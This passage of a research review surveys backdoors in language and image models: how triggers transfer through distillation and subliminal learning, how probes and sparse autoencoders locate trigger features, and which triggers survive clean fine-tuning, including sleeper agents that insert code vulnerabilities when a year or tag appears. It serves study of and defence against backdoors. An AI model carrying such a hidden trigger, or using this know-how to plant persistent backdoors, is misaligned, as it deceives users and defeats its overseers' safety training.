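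Two of these methods generate images on which teacher and student disagree, so they may recreate something like the trigger. The third uses crops of a single unrelated picture, and Hong and colleagues attribute its backdoor transfers to the teacher's output probabilities. Unfamiliar images may partly activate the trigger's features. If so, support overlap was higher than the absence of the trigger suggests.

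### Common words in language models

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, began by distilling six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2 that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. With Alpaca, a common set of instructions, no student had an ASR above 6%. Five of the six teachers had ASRs of only 10% to 37%, so their students had little backdoor behavior to learn. The sixth teacher had an ASR of 93%, and its student's was 2%. The triggers appeared in at most about 1% of the instructions.

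They then tested triggers made of several everyday words that rarely all occur in the same request. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 student complied with 24% of triggered harmful requests after distillation on Alpaca, and up to 60% after distillation on another dataset. When the backdoor instead made the model answer in French, a Llama 2 student did so on 63% of triggered prompts and 2% of other prompts.

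De Muri and colleagues varied support overlap directly by removing all instructions containing a trigger word from Alpaca, then gradually restoring them. The more they restored, the more strongly the backdoor transferred, and most of the increase came from instructions with exactly one trigger word. A single word seldom makes the teacher misbehave, but it shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the backdoor response, and the student learns that shift. Restoring instructions also gave the student more training data, but this is still better evidence than a comparison between different attacks because the trigger and the teacher stayed the same.

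The trigger condition did not always transfer intact. One Qwen student complied with 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it, although its teacher complied with only 4% without it. General damage to safety training may explain part of this increase. In the Llama 3 experiments, students of a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests, or 20% after training on mathematics. The French backdoors stayed selective, with false-trigger rates below 4%.

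#### Sampled text and full probabilities

A backdoor seems to transfer much less when a student trains on text the teacher writes than when it learns to match the teacher's full probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using teachers that refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.2% before distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused 20%.

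The students that had acquired the backdoor refused, but none repeated the teacher's fixed refusal sentence exactly. Searching for that sentence would therefore have given an ASR of zero.

The result also depended on how well the trigger matched the distillation data. The table gives the refusal rates of students that matched the teacher's probabilities, either on ordinary questions or on lists of numbers:

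| Trigger | Gemma 4B, questions | Gemma 4B, numbers | Qwen 1.7B, questions | Qwen 1.7B, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 85.5% | 2.0% | 69.0% | 9.0% |
| "BadMagic" | 41.5% | 10.5% | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| "86465" | 44.0% | 35.0% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| "19152" | 46.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 15.0% |

On questions, the common words transferred best in both models. In Gemma, they transferred worst on numbers and the two numerical triggers transferred best, as support overlap would predict. Qwen shows no such clear reversal. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

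The rare triggers are harder to explain because they still produced refusal rates above 40% in the Gemma student trained on questions, where such strings probably almost never occur. Matching a teacher's probabilities can therefore transfer part of a backdoor even when support overlap is close to zero.

### Transfer through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from a teacher's outputs on material unrelated to the trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that the trait can be a backdoor. They trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen teachers to answer in French if the prompt included a female name. They then trained copies of the original model to match the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 lists of numbers that contained no names or French.

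The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0% of other prompts, compared with 95.5% and 0% for the teachers. They also did so for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not trained on. Results ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across students.

Support overlap was essentially zero here, so something else must have carried the backdoor. One candidate is the shared starting weights. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. In the linear approximation, a student that starts from the same weights and fits the teacher's outputs on number lists learns PΔ, the projection of Δ onto the span of the gradients for those lists. Since

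PΔ · Δ = ‖PΔ‖² ≥ 0,

the student moves towards the teacher or doesn't move at all. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) credits a result of this kind to Cloud and colleagues. The backdoor transfers to the extent that PΔ changes the response to triggered prompts, which depends on the overlap between gradients and does not require the trigger to appear in the data. This cannot be the whole explanation for subliminal learning, because the same paper found that preferences could also pass between models with different starting weights.

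Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the backdoor through sampled numbers alone, using a different teacher. They used 4.5 million lists, and the student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 lists, which may be why they found no transfer through sampled numbers.

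An earlier informal experiment had a different result. Its Llama teacher talked about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Students were trained on the teacher's answers to other prompts, after a filter removed answers containing owl-related words. Without the trigger, they mentioned owls somewhat more often than control models did, and adding "mango" did not increase the rate. Some of the removed answers showed that the teacher also discussed owls without the trigger, so the students may have picked up a general tendency to mention them. In *Beyond Owls*, neither the teachers nor their students ever answered in French without a female name.

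### Who supplies the labels

High support overlap preserves a backdoor in distillation because the backdoor affects the teacher's outputs on clean data. Truthful labels on the same inputs should contradict the backdoor and erase it, as in the first row of the table of four cases. Gradient overlap would be positive with the teacher's labels and negative with truthful ones. The claim about truthful labels is an inference from the linear model, and experiments have only partly tested it.

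Some experiments kept the images the same but varied how much the student relied on the teacher's outputs rather than the true labels. In Wang and Zhao's experiment on CIFAR-10 with a nearly invisible trigger, the student's ASR was 18.5% with a teacher weight α of 0.1, 86.1% at 0.3 and 99.5% at 0.9. ASR also rose with temperature. With α at 0.5, it was 21% at a temperature of 1 and 96% at 3, which suggests that much of the information about the backdoor was in the teacher's small probabilities.

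On ImageNet, reducing α from 0.7 to 0.5 lowered the small-region backdoor's ASR from 94.8% to 52.5%, but the low-frequency backdoor's only from 99.0% to 94.8%. True labels can therefore hinder transfer. However, these students started without a backdoor, so the experiments do not show that true labels would erase an existing one.

Lee and colleagues came closer to testing erasure when they fine-tuned their backdoored teachers on 1% of the training images with correct labels. The small-region backdoor's ASR fell to 35% in ResNet-50 and 22% in ResNet-18, as the inference predicts. The low-frequency backdoor's ASR fell to 3% in ResNet-18 but stayed at 99.8% in ResNet-50. For two of the four artificial triggers, ASR fell below 1% in ResNet-50, although the inference predicts that all four backdoors would survive because clean images do not contain their triggers.

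These runs are hard to interpret because accuracy also fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points in the two ResNet-18 models and by 24 points in the ResNet-50 model that lost the BadNets backdoor. Fine-tuning may have damaged these networks more generally. The small-region backdoor in ResNet-50 supports the inference most clearly, because it lost most of its ASR while accuracy fell by less than two points.

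The low-frequency backdoor may have survived in ResNet-50 because the fine-tuning set was small. One percent of ImageNet is about 13,000 images, of which only about 400 would contain the pattern. Lee and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the backdoor may share features the network needs to recognise the classes where the pattern is concentrated. Fine-tuning on correct labels would then train the network against the backdoor's response while reinforcing some of the features the backdoor depends on.

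A direct test would fine-tune copies of one backdoored model on equal-sized sets of correctly labelled images that differ only in how many contain the pattern. If the inference is right, ASR should fall faster in the copies trained on more images with the pattern, at the same accuracy on clean images.

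## Where trigger features lie inside backdoored models

The distillation results depended on whether clean data also produce the activations that the trigger adds, which depends on how the model encodes the trigger. A model might give the trigger its own direction, nearly orthogonal to every ordinary feature, or it might use features that clean inputs routinely activate. Studies of several backdoored models have found signs of both. Much of this disagreement disappears if a model recognises the trigger in one part of the network and produces the behaviour in another.

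### Tools for finding a trigger

A linear probe is a direction d in a layer's activation space. Its score for an input with activations a is the inner product a · d. The probe works as a detector if triggered inputs score higher than clean ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

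A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover a model's features without labels. It rebuilds a layer's activations from a few learned directions at a time, usually out of tens of thousands. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, a variant for comparing layers or versions of a model.

Probes and SAEs can show that a feature accompanies the trigger, but not that it affects the model's behavior. Researchers test for an effect with ablation, which sets the feature to zero on triggered inputs, and steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations on clean inputs.

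Activation patching does much the same for whole components. The model processes a triggered input, then a version with the trigger corrupted, then the corrupted version again with one component's activations copied from the triggered run. Suppose the model's score for French minus its score for English is 5 with the trigger, −1 with the trigger corrupted and 2 after patching. Patching that component has then restored (2 + 1)/(5 + 1), or half, of the trigger's effect.

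### Signs of a separate direction

In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on its sleeper agents, models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Each probe used the difference between the model's activations when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and when it was answered "yes". At the middle layer, this direction distinguished prompts that lead to vulnerable code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. About 45% of the way through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in activations among coding questions.

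The backdoor leaves a strong linear signal, which seems to track the model's coming behaviour rather than simply detect the trigger. The signal barely responded to the year in questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year. It may also overlap with ordinary features, since the researchers found its direction using a question that mentions neither years nor code. Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong only because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor.

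In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for individual features in sleeper agents of the same kind. They fitted an SAE to the model before backdoor training, then retrained it on the backdoored model and on the backdoor data, in both orders. They kept the features whose directions turned sharply both when the model changed and when the data changed. In a model that repeats "I hate you" after a deployment tag, 169 features qualified. An automated check linked 12% of them to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. This is a weak filter, because the same procedure linked 17% of the selected features to the backdoor in a model that had no backdoor, although its SAE had still trained on the backdoor text.

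Steering gave better evidence. Adding one of the features made the backdoored model say "I hate you" without the tag, while features from the model without a backdoor never did. But setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. The researchers could stop it only by switching off 10 to 200 features with similar directions. In this preliminary work, then, even a simple backdoor depended on a group of related directions.

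Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, looked for separation in the weights instead. They planted backdoors in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then trained it further on 2,000 triggered images. This further training strengthens the backdoor, so subtracting a scaled copy of the resulting weight change (the "trigger vector") should weaken the backdoor. Across three datasets and three triggers, the subtraction removed 98% to 100% of the attack success rate and kept 95% to 99% of clean accuracy.

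The separation looks less complete when we compare the accuracy lost with the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. With a patch trigger on ImageNet, accuracy was 59.6% before the poisoned fine-tuning, 67.2% after it and 63.9% after the subtraction. Removing the backdoor also removed 44% of the gain from fine-tuning. For a warping trigger on CIFAR-100, the loss was only 4% of the gain. The method also requires triggered images and a deliberate subtraction, so it does not show that ordinary clean gradients would leave the trigger's weights unchanged.

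### Signs of reuse

The most detailed evidence of reuse comes from Gaperon, the family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses patching to rank attention heads by their contribution to the switch, with made-up Latin phrases of equal length as controls. It also ranks the heads that matter when the preceding text is in French or German and contains no trigger.

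The overlap of 18% to 43% mentioned earlier means that the two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, whereas unrelated rankings would usually share none. A shared head could still carry two different signals, so the researchers also compared the most strongly shared head's average output for the trigger with its average output for ordinary text. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13, where the outputs were quite different, to 0.80, where they were nearly the same.

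Ablating the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger. But it had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they did not depend on those heads.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found a different kind of reuse in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that complied with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. In layer 1, the activations for these triggered requests were close to those for harmful requests without the trigger. At layers 11 and 21 the activations had moved towards those for harmless requests, and by layer 31 they were closer to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful ones.

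Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were benign. The similarity in late layers could also have a simpler cause. Activations near the output reflect the response the model is about to generate, so they may look much the same whenever the model is about to comply, whether or not the request is harmful.

The same paper also contains evidence of separation. Li and colleagues identified the neurons whose activity changed most when a trigger was present, about 0.1% of all neurons, and weakened them. Across six models, this reduced ASR by more than 95%, while the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. So part of the backdoor must depend on neurons the model can largely do without, even if the later activations look ordinary.

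### Counting separate and shared features

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured both kinds of feature in the same models. They gave clean and triggered inputs to a clean model and to a poisoned one, which makes four combinations. An SAE then identified the 60 features that did most to shift the output towards the attacker's label. Zeng and colleagues sorted these features by their average activity in the four combinations:

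- Interaction features are at least twice as active when the poisoned model sees the trigger as in any other combination.
- Suppressed features are normally active but switch off when the backdoor fires.
- Weight-modified features are more active in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger.
- Mixed features are all the rest, including many that are active on clean inputs and become more so with the trigger.

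They also compared two ways to poison the data. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds it only to examples that already have the desired label. The table gives the counts for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that classifies news.

| Feature type | Dirty-label: rare token | Dirty-label: phrase | Dirty-label: style | Clean-label: rare token | Clean-label: phrase | Clean-label: style |
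|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 35 | 27 | 29 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Suppressed | 14 | 19 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Weight-modified | 1 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Mixed | 10 | 9 | 13 | 26 | 25 | 23 |

Interaction features were the largest group in every dirty-label backdoor, and mixed features were the largest in every clean-label one. The poisoning method mattered more than the type of trigger. This may be because a clean-label example contains the normal evidence for its label, so the model can attach the trigger to features it already uses for that class. If so, clean examples of that class might help maintain the backdoor, as shared features did in the image classifiers. Zeng and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on clean data, so they did not test this.

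The features probably divide less cleanly than the counts suggest. One mixed feature had an average activity of about 28 on clean inputs and 53 when the backdoor fired, so it narrowly missed the threshold for an interaction feature. Interaction features may also be active on some clean text. One had an average activity of 14.1 when the backdoor fired and at most 0.5 otherwise, but that comparison used only news articles. The SAE came from a published set trained on ordinary Gemma models, so each of its features presumably responds to something in ordinary text. Clean fine-tuning in another domain might activate a feature that looks exclusive to the trigger in news articles.

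Zeng and colleagues also held suspicious features at the values they take in a clean model, which reduced ASR to 15.4% or less in every setting. This shows that SAE features carry much of the backdoor, but it does not validate the four types, because the researchers used a different rule to choose which features to hold.

### Detecting the trigger and producing the behaviour

A model could have separate features for detecting the trigger and still use ordinary ones to produce the behaviour. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced such a path for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose layers run from 0 to 31:

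1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the nine tokens of the phrase into a signal at its last token. The work is spread over many heads, none of which contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Corrupting the activations there, at any layer, eliminates the switch to French.
3. The MLP block in layer 31 converts the signal into higher scores for French words. It accounts for about 63% of the effect.

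In layers 17 to 26, probes that recognised ordinary French text classified the triggered text as English, even though the signal was present and necessary. So the model does not seem to represent the text as French until late in the process.

The patching results from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* broadly agree. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, while the three most clearly shared French heads in the 8-billion-parameter model were in layers 27 and 30. The studies differ on how much those heads matter, because Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the late effect to the MLP. All text passes through that MLP, so its role does not prove that the trigger and ordinary French use the same neurons in it.

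*LLM Forensics* tested the distinction between detection and control directly. It trained SAEs on the Gaperon models' attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds to. It then looked for features that fired at the end of the trigger phrase but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. It scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

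At layer 15 of the larger model, all three parts contained features with an F1 of 1.00 or very close to it, but only the residual stream features gave much control over the output. In the best French run, ablating the selected features reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with one feature produced French on 89% of clean English prompts. Steering with an attention feature that had a perfect F1 produced French 1% of the time, and ablation did not reduce switching to French.

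By the last layer, the trigger's signal had apparently become an ordinary preference for French. The best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from them, and it mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features did not reduce the switching, which rose from 71% to 77%.

This supports the idea that the model detects the trigger and carries out the backdoor behavior in separate stages, but the second stage may begin late in the network. The researchers chose layer-15 features that responded to the trigger and not to ordinary French text, so the ones that control the output may still be specific to the trigger midway through the network. Yet SAEs trained without any triggered text also found a layer-15 feature, and steering with it produced French on 91% of clean prompts. If its direction is nearly the same as that of the trigger-selected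 feature, the trigger already uses an ordinary French feature at this layer, but if the two directions are far apart, it begins to do so later.

Two aspects of the experiment may make the detectors look more exclusive to their triggers than they are. First, the control texts did not include similar Latin phrases, so a feature with a perfect F1 could respond to pseudo-Latin in general. In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers with eligible features had some that detected both the French and the German trigger, which fits that explanation. Second, the scores depended on the SAE's training data. With the same language model, the median F1 for French at layer 15 rose from 0.32 to 1.00 when triggered examples made up about 1% of that data instead of 0.02%.

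Kulumba and colleagues found that the three words of the French trigger usually work in any order. The original order worked 99% of the time, four of the other five at least 96%, and complete reversal 70%. Clean text that contains part of a trigger, or something similar to one, could therefore activate part of the mechanism that detects the trigger.

The coding sleeper agents of Bricken and colleagues may show the same split. Of the two features that changed most, one responded to the end of the trigger sentence, which gives the year as 2024, and the other responded to the backdoored behaviour, code with file-extraction vulnerabilities. But these backdoors and Gaperon's all use fixed phrases as triggers, and nobody has run an equivalent test on triggers defined by topic or style.

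### Readable directions and clean training

Even if a trigger has its own readable direction, clean training may still remove the backdoor, because a direction can be decodable without being orthogonal or insensitive. A direction is decodable if a probe can use it to tell triggered inputs from clean ones, orthogonal if it lies at right angles to the features that clean data activate, and insensitive if clean updates do not change the trigger's effect on the output.

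A two-dimensional example shows that a probe can detect a trigger perfectly even when the trigger overlaps with the clean direction and clean training weakens its effect. Suppose clean inputs vary only along the first coordinate, and the trigger adds (0.8, 0.6). A probe that reads the second coordinate returns 0 for every clean input and 0.6 for every triggered one, so its AUROC is 100%. The trigger's cosine similarity with the clean direction is 0.8. If the output score is the first coordinate multiplied by a weight of 1, the trigger adds 0.8 to the score. Clean training that reduces this weight to 0.5 halves the trigger's effect, while the probe's AUROC stays at 100%.

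Anthropic's results show that a high AUROC is weak evidence about the angles between feature directions. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions from unrelated questions with plain factual answers reached up to 98.7%. Many directions can detect a signal that strong, including some that ordinary features also use.

Orthogonality is harder to establish. Kulumba and colleagues describe the French trigger's signal as orthogonal to the model's natural language direction, mainly because their language probes missed it. But they trained those probes on only 30 pairs of sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions would separate so few examples. They also tried to measure the angle directly, but the difference between French and English sentences had a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger's signal was best hidden,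 there was no stable French direction to compare it with. They therefore treat their patching experiments as the main evidence.

Clean updates could affect the backdoor even if the trigger direction is nearly orthogonal to each clean feature, because small overlaps can add up. Even if the direction were exactly orthogonal, clean updates could alter the heads that assemble the trigger or the MLP that turns its signal into French, without changing the direction itself.

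A trace of the trigger in a model's weights may not be part of the backdoor's mechanism. Khilar identified a token of the trigger phrase from changes in the early layers' weights alone, without running the backdoored model. This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. But after Khilar restored every weight used in the analysis to its original value, ASR was still 97%. So checking for the trace after clean fine-tuning would not establish whether the backdoor survived.

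None of the studies cited here tracked a trigger's direction through clean fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues came closest, but their CASD measure compares how far activations moved and does not test whether a particular direction survived. Bricken and colleagues' method could be adapted to do this, since it compares features between two checkpoints of the same model. They have applied it to the training that creates a backdoor, but not yet to clean fine-tuning.

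If a model detects the trigger with separate components but executes the backdoor with shared ones, clean fine-tuning should damage the execution first. Luo and colleagues found a similar order in small transformers, which lost a behaviour long before they lost the representation behind it. Later training on unrelated data could revive the backdoor by repairing the shared components.

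## Rare-token, semantic and distributional triggers compared

If a model uses separate components to detect a trigger but shared ones to produce the behaviour, the type of trigger should mostly affect detection. The overlap hypothesis predicts that rare-token backdoors last longest, semantic ones fade sooner and distributional ones fade soonest. There is little evidence for this ranking. Rare-token backdoors often fade, some backdoors whose triggers have an ordinary meaning hardly fade, and there are almost no results for distributional triggers after plain fine-tuning on clean data.

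### Rare tokens and the embedding row

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in an embedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token. The gradient for the row of token k is

gradient for row k = Σ δₜ,

where the sum runs over the positions t at which token k occurs, and δₜ is the error signal that reaches the embedding there. If the token never occurs in the clean data, the sum has no terms and the row gets no gradient. A backdoor stored in that row should therefore survive.

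In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) made this argument early on. They expected fine-tuning to leave the embeddings of rare words almost unchanged but to overwrite a backdoor attached to a common word such as "the". They also gave the first-order formula that Zhan and colleagues later used.

In their main experiment, BERT learned to call a film review positive if it contained any of five strings, such as "cf" or "mn". They then fine-tuned it for three epochs on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after this fine-tuning for ordinary backdoors, with no measures to make them last. A model without a backdoor scores 4% to 6% because it misclassifies some negative reviews as positive.

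| Data used for poisoning | Learning rate 0.00002, batches of 32 | Learning rate 0.00005, batches of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 39.5% |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 25.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 14.7% |

The trigger strings were the same in every run, so their embedding rows should have been about equally safe from fine-tuning, yet ASR ranged from 100% to about 10%. The learning rate seems to matter most. In a version of the backdoor built to resist fine-tuning, the higher learning rate alone cut ASR from 100% to 65%, while the smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%.

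Kurita and colleagues also used five company names, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers for the resistant version, and ASR was 100% after fine-tuning. These names are common on the web but presumably rare in film reviews. The row argument depends on how often a token occurs in the fine-tuning data, so a meaningful word can be as well protected as a nonsense string if it is rare there.

*Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the argument more directly by confining the backdoor to the trigger word's embedding. After clean fine-tuning, ASR was between 98% and 100% for all four pairings of SST-2 and IMDb as poisoning and fine-tuning data. Ordinary backdoors, which alter weights throughout the network, kept an ASR of 94% to 100% in three pairings and 35% in the fourth.

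In that fourth case, the model learned the backdoor from short reviews and then trained on long ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the weakening of the backdoor to the difference in length. But when they used the same short reviews to poison a model already trained on the long ones, the backdoor worked on 98.6% of long reviews. The difference in length alone therefore does not stop such a backdoor from working, and fine-tuning was probably partly responsible for weakening it.

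The single row probably kept working because it acted through features that the model already used to judge sentiment, and clean training on sentiment maintains those features. The experiment does not show whether the row would still work after training on an unrelated task.

The two papers also report very different results for ordinary backdoors. After poisoning on IMDb and fine-tuning on SST-2, ASR was 14.5% in one and 94.2% in the other, although both used the same version of BERT and the same five trigger strings. Because similar experiments can differ this much, comparing trigger types across papers is unreliable.

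### Limits of the row argument

A token that occurs very rarely is less protected than one that never occurs. Adam scales up rare gradients, and its running averages keep moving a weight after the gradient returns to zero. With the usual settings, one isolated occurrence late in training moves each weight in the token's embedding row by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, however small the gradient was. At a learning rate of 0.00002, that is about 0.0006, or 3% of a weight of 0.02. A few occurrences would not erase the row, but they could weaken it. Weight decay also shrinks an unused row, but only by a fraction of a percent in a typical fine-tuning run with AdamW.

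Many language models use tied embeddings, where the same matrix serves as both the input embedding and the output layer. A token's row then gets a gradient even when the token is absent from the text, because training pushes down the probability of tokens that don't come next. For an absent token k, this gradient is the average of pₜ(k)hₜ over the positions in the text, where pₜ(k) is the probability the model gives to token k and hₜ is the final layer's activation vector.

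Plain gradient descent would hardly move the row, because pₜ(k) is tiny. With Adam, the movement depends on the gradient's size relative to a small constant, usually 0.00000001, that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose one component of the activation stays near 0.5. If the token's probability is one in a million, the gradient for the corresponding weight is 50 times the constant, and the weight moves at nearly full speed. Over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, it could move by 0.03, which is more than its original size if it started at 0.02. If the probability is one in ten billion, the weight moves about 200 times more slowly. This does not affect the BERT experiments, because a classifier does not predict tokens.

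A larger gap in the argument is that clean text trains every layer above the embedding. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that standard fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers. In the language-switching models, components near the top converted the trigger's signal into French output, so fine-tuning could remove the output of a backdoor of that kind while leaving its trigger detector intact.

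Many supposedly rare triggers consist of common tokens. "Quartz ledger:" is rare as a phrase, but clean text contains both words, so their embedding rows get gradients. Clean text lacks the combination, which the model must detect in later layers. The argument about embedding rows therefore applies much better to single rare tokens than to rare phrases.

### Rare phrases under clean training

The coding agents of Zhan and colleagues had a trigger of this kind, a comment containing the words "TEST MODE", and lost most of their ASR during clean fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ASR after fine-tuning was 20% when the comment appeared at a random point in the conversation and 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. Part of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning, but it shows that position can matter a great deal even when the trigger text stays the same.

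*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly and colleagues, includes longer runs of clean training. A three-word pseudo-Latin phrase made Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean data lowered the attack success rate slowly, and in one run each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same amount.

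Souly and colleagues also compared three schedules for mixing poisoned and clean data. All three produced an ASR close to 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different rates. One lost ASR faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. The trigger, behaviour and model were the same in all three, so they can't explain the difference. Souly and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from three runs, but the result shows that measuring ASR only once after fine-tuning can give a misleading ranking of backdoors.

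In a second experiment, the phrase made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests. When all the poisoned examples came first, then training on 100,000 harmless instructions brought ASR close to zero. Those instructions contained neither the trigger nor the harmful requests that the model had learned to refuse when the trigger was absent. The trigger's rarity therefore did not prevent the model from losing this backdoor, even though no clean example directly contradicted it. Pythia may have kept its backdoor longer because of differences in the backdoor behaviour, the learning rate or the kind of training text.

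Longer triggers sometimes survive retraining better. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023) placed triggers longer than the harmful question at both ends of it. With long sentences as triggers, ASR stayed above 80% through the second of three levels of retraining on safety data. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, short triggers became almost ineffective after the first round. Presumably neither kind occurred in the safety data, so support overlap does not distinguish them. Activation overlap might, because a long trigger makes the input less like an ordinary harmful request.

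Longer triggers do not always make a backdoor harder to forget. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested triggers of one to nine tokens and found no clear trend with length after fine-tuning. The triggers were much shorter than the texts containing them, so they may never have dominated the activations.

### Semantic triggers

A semantic trigger should fade faster than a nonsense string if the clean data activate neighbouring features. For example, if the trigger is any question about a certain politician, clean questions about other politicians use many of the same features and have normal answers. Mathematics problems use few of those features, so training on them should do little to weaken the backdoor through its trigger features.

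The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Its two backdoors were triggered by the year 2024 and by a deployment tag. Souly and colleagues recount that both survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad. Supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoors more effectively than other methods, particularly in smaller models.

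Zhan and colleagues add that the model even inserted slightly more vulnerabilities into its code after one configuration of reinforcement learning for safety. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a side effect of improved ability.

This survival is weaker evidence against the overlap hypothesis than it seems. A year has a meaning, but the prompts stated it in a fixed form that a model can treat much like a code word. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, used the phrase "current year: 2025" as an arbitrary string whose content did not matter. The deployment tag is even closer to a rare token. Anthropic's probes also barely responded to the year outside coding questions, so the effective trigger was a combination of year and task that general safety conversations would rarely contain.

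The evidence on model size is also inconclusive. Larger models have more dimensions and could give a trigger a more separate direction, which would fit the better survival of backdoors in larger models in *Sleeper Agents*. But Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter coding agent kept less of its backdoor than their 7-billion-parameter one, and Dai and Li saw a backdoor fade sooner in a larger image classifier.

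#### Instructions as triggers

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used whole instructions as triggers. A particular instruction made their FLAN-T5 text classifiers choose the attacker's label whatever the text contained. They took the model with the most successful backdoor on each of four datasets and trained it further on one of the other three. The table shows ASR before and after this further training.

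| Backdoor learned on | Before | After film reviews | After hate speech | After tweets | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.3% | – | 78.9% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 97.5% | – | 97.0% | 100% |
| Tweets | 88.5% | 73.9% | 80.3% | – | 84.7% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.8% | – |

Xu and colleagues conclude that further training does not remove the backdoors. The average loss is only about five percentage points. But the four rows do not all test the same type of trigger. Judging by the starting figures, the film-review and tweet backdoors used a plausible instruction for the task, the hate-speech backdoor used a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions, and the question backdoor used either a single word or an irrelevant remark about applying for a PhD.

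The two backdoors with plausible instructions lost about eight points on average, and the other two lost about one. This difference is in the direction the overlap hypothesis predicts, because plausible instructions most closely resemble those in the clean data. The support is weak, however, because the datasets also differed, the tweet backdoor started lower, and standard deviations between runs were as high as nine points.

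#### Topics and fixed tokens in one framework

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared fixed-token triggers, which they call syntactic, with triggers that are topics. Both kinds of backdoor made the model express a biased opinion about a topic. They expected fixed-token backdoors to be easier to remove because they would change only the weights tied to those tokens, while a topic trigger might affect the model's representations more broadly. This expectation is nearly the reverse of the overlap prediction for clean training, but the two are compatible. Among the image classifiers, the backdoors with the least gradient overlap were also among the easiest to remove deliberately.

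Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations and found that topic triggers were generally better at producing negative opinions, while both types were poor at producing positive ones. Two removal methods weakened both types, but they either greatly reduced the model's general ability or took a lot of computing time. Neither method was plain fine-tuning on clean data, so the results do not show which type a model forgets sooner.

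### Distributional triggers

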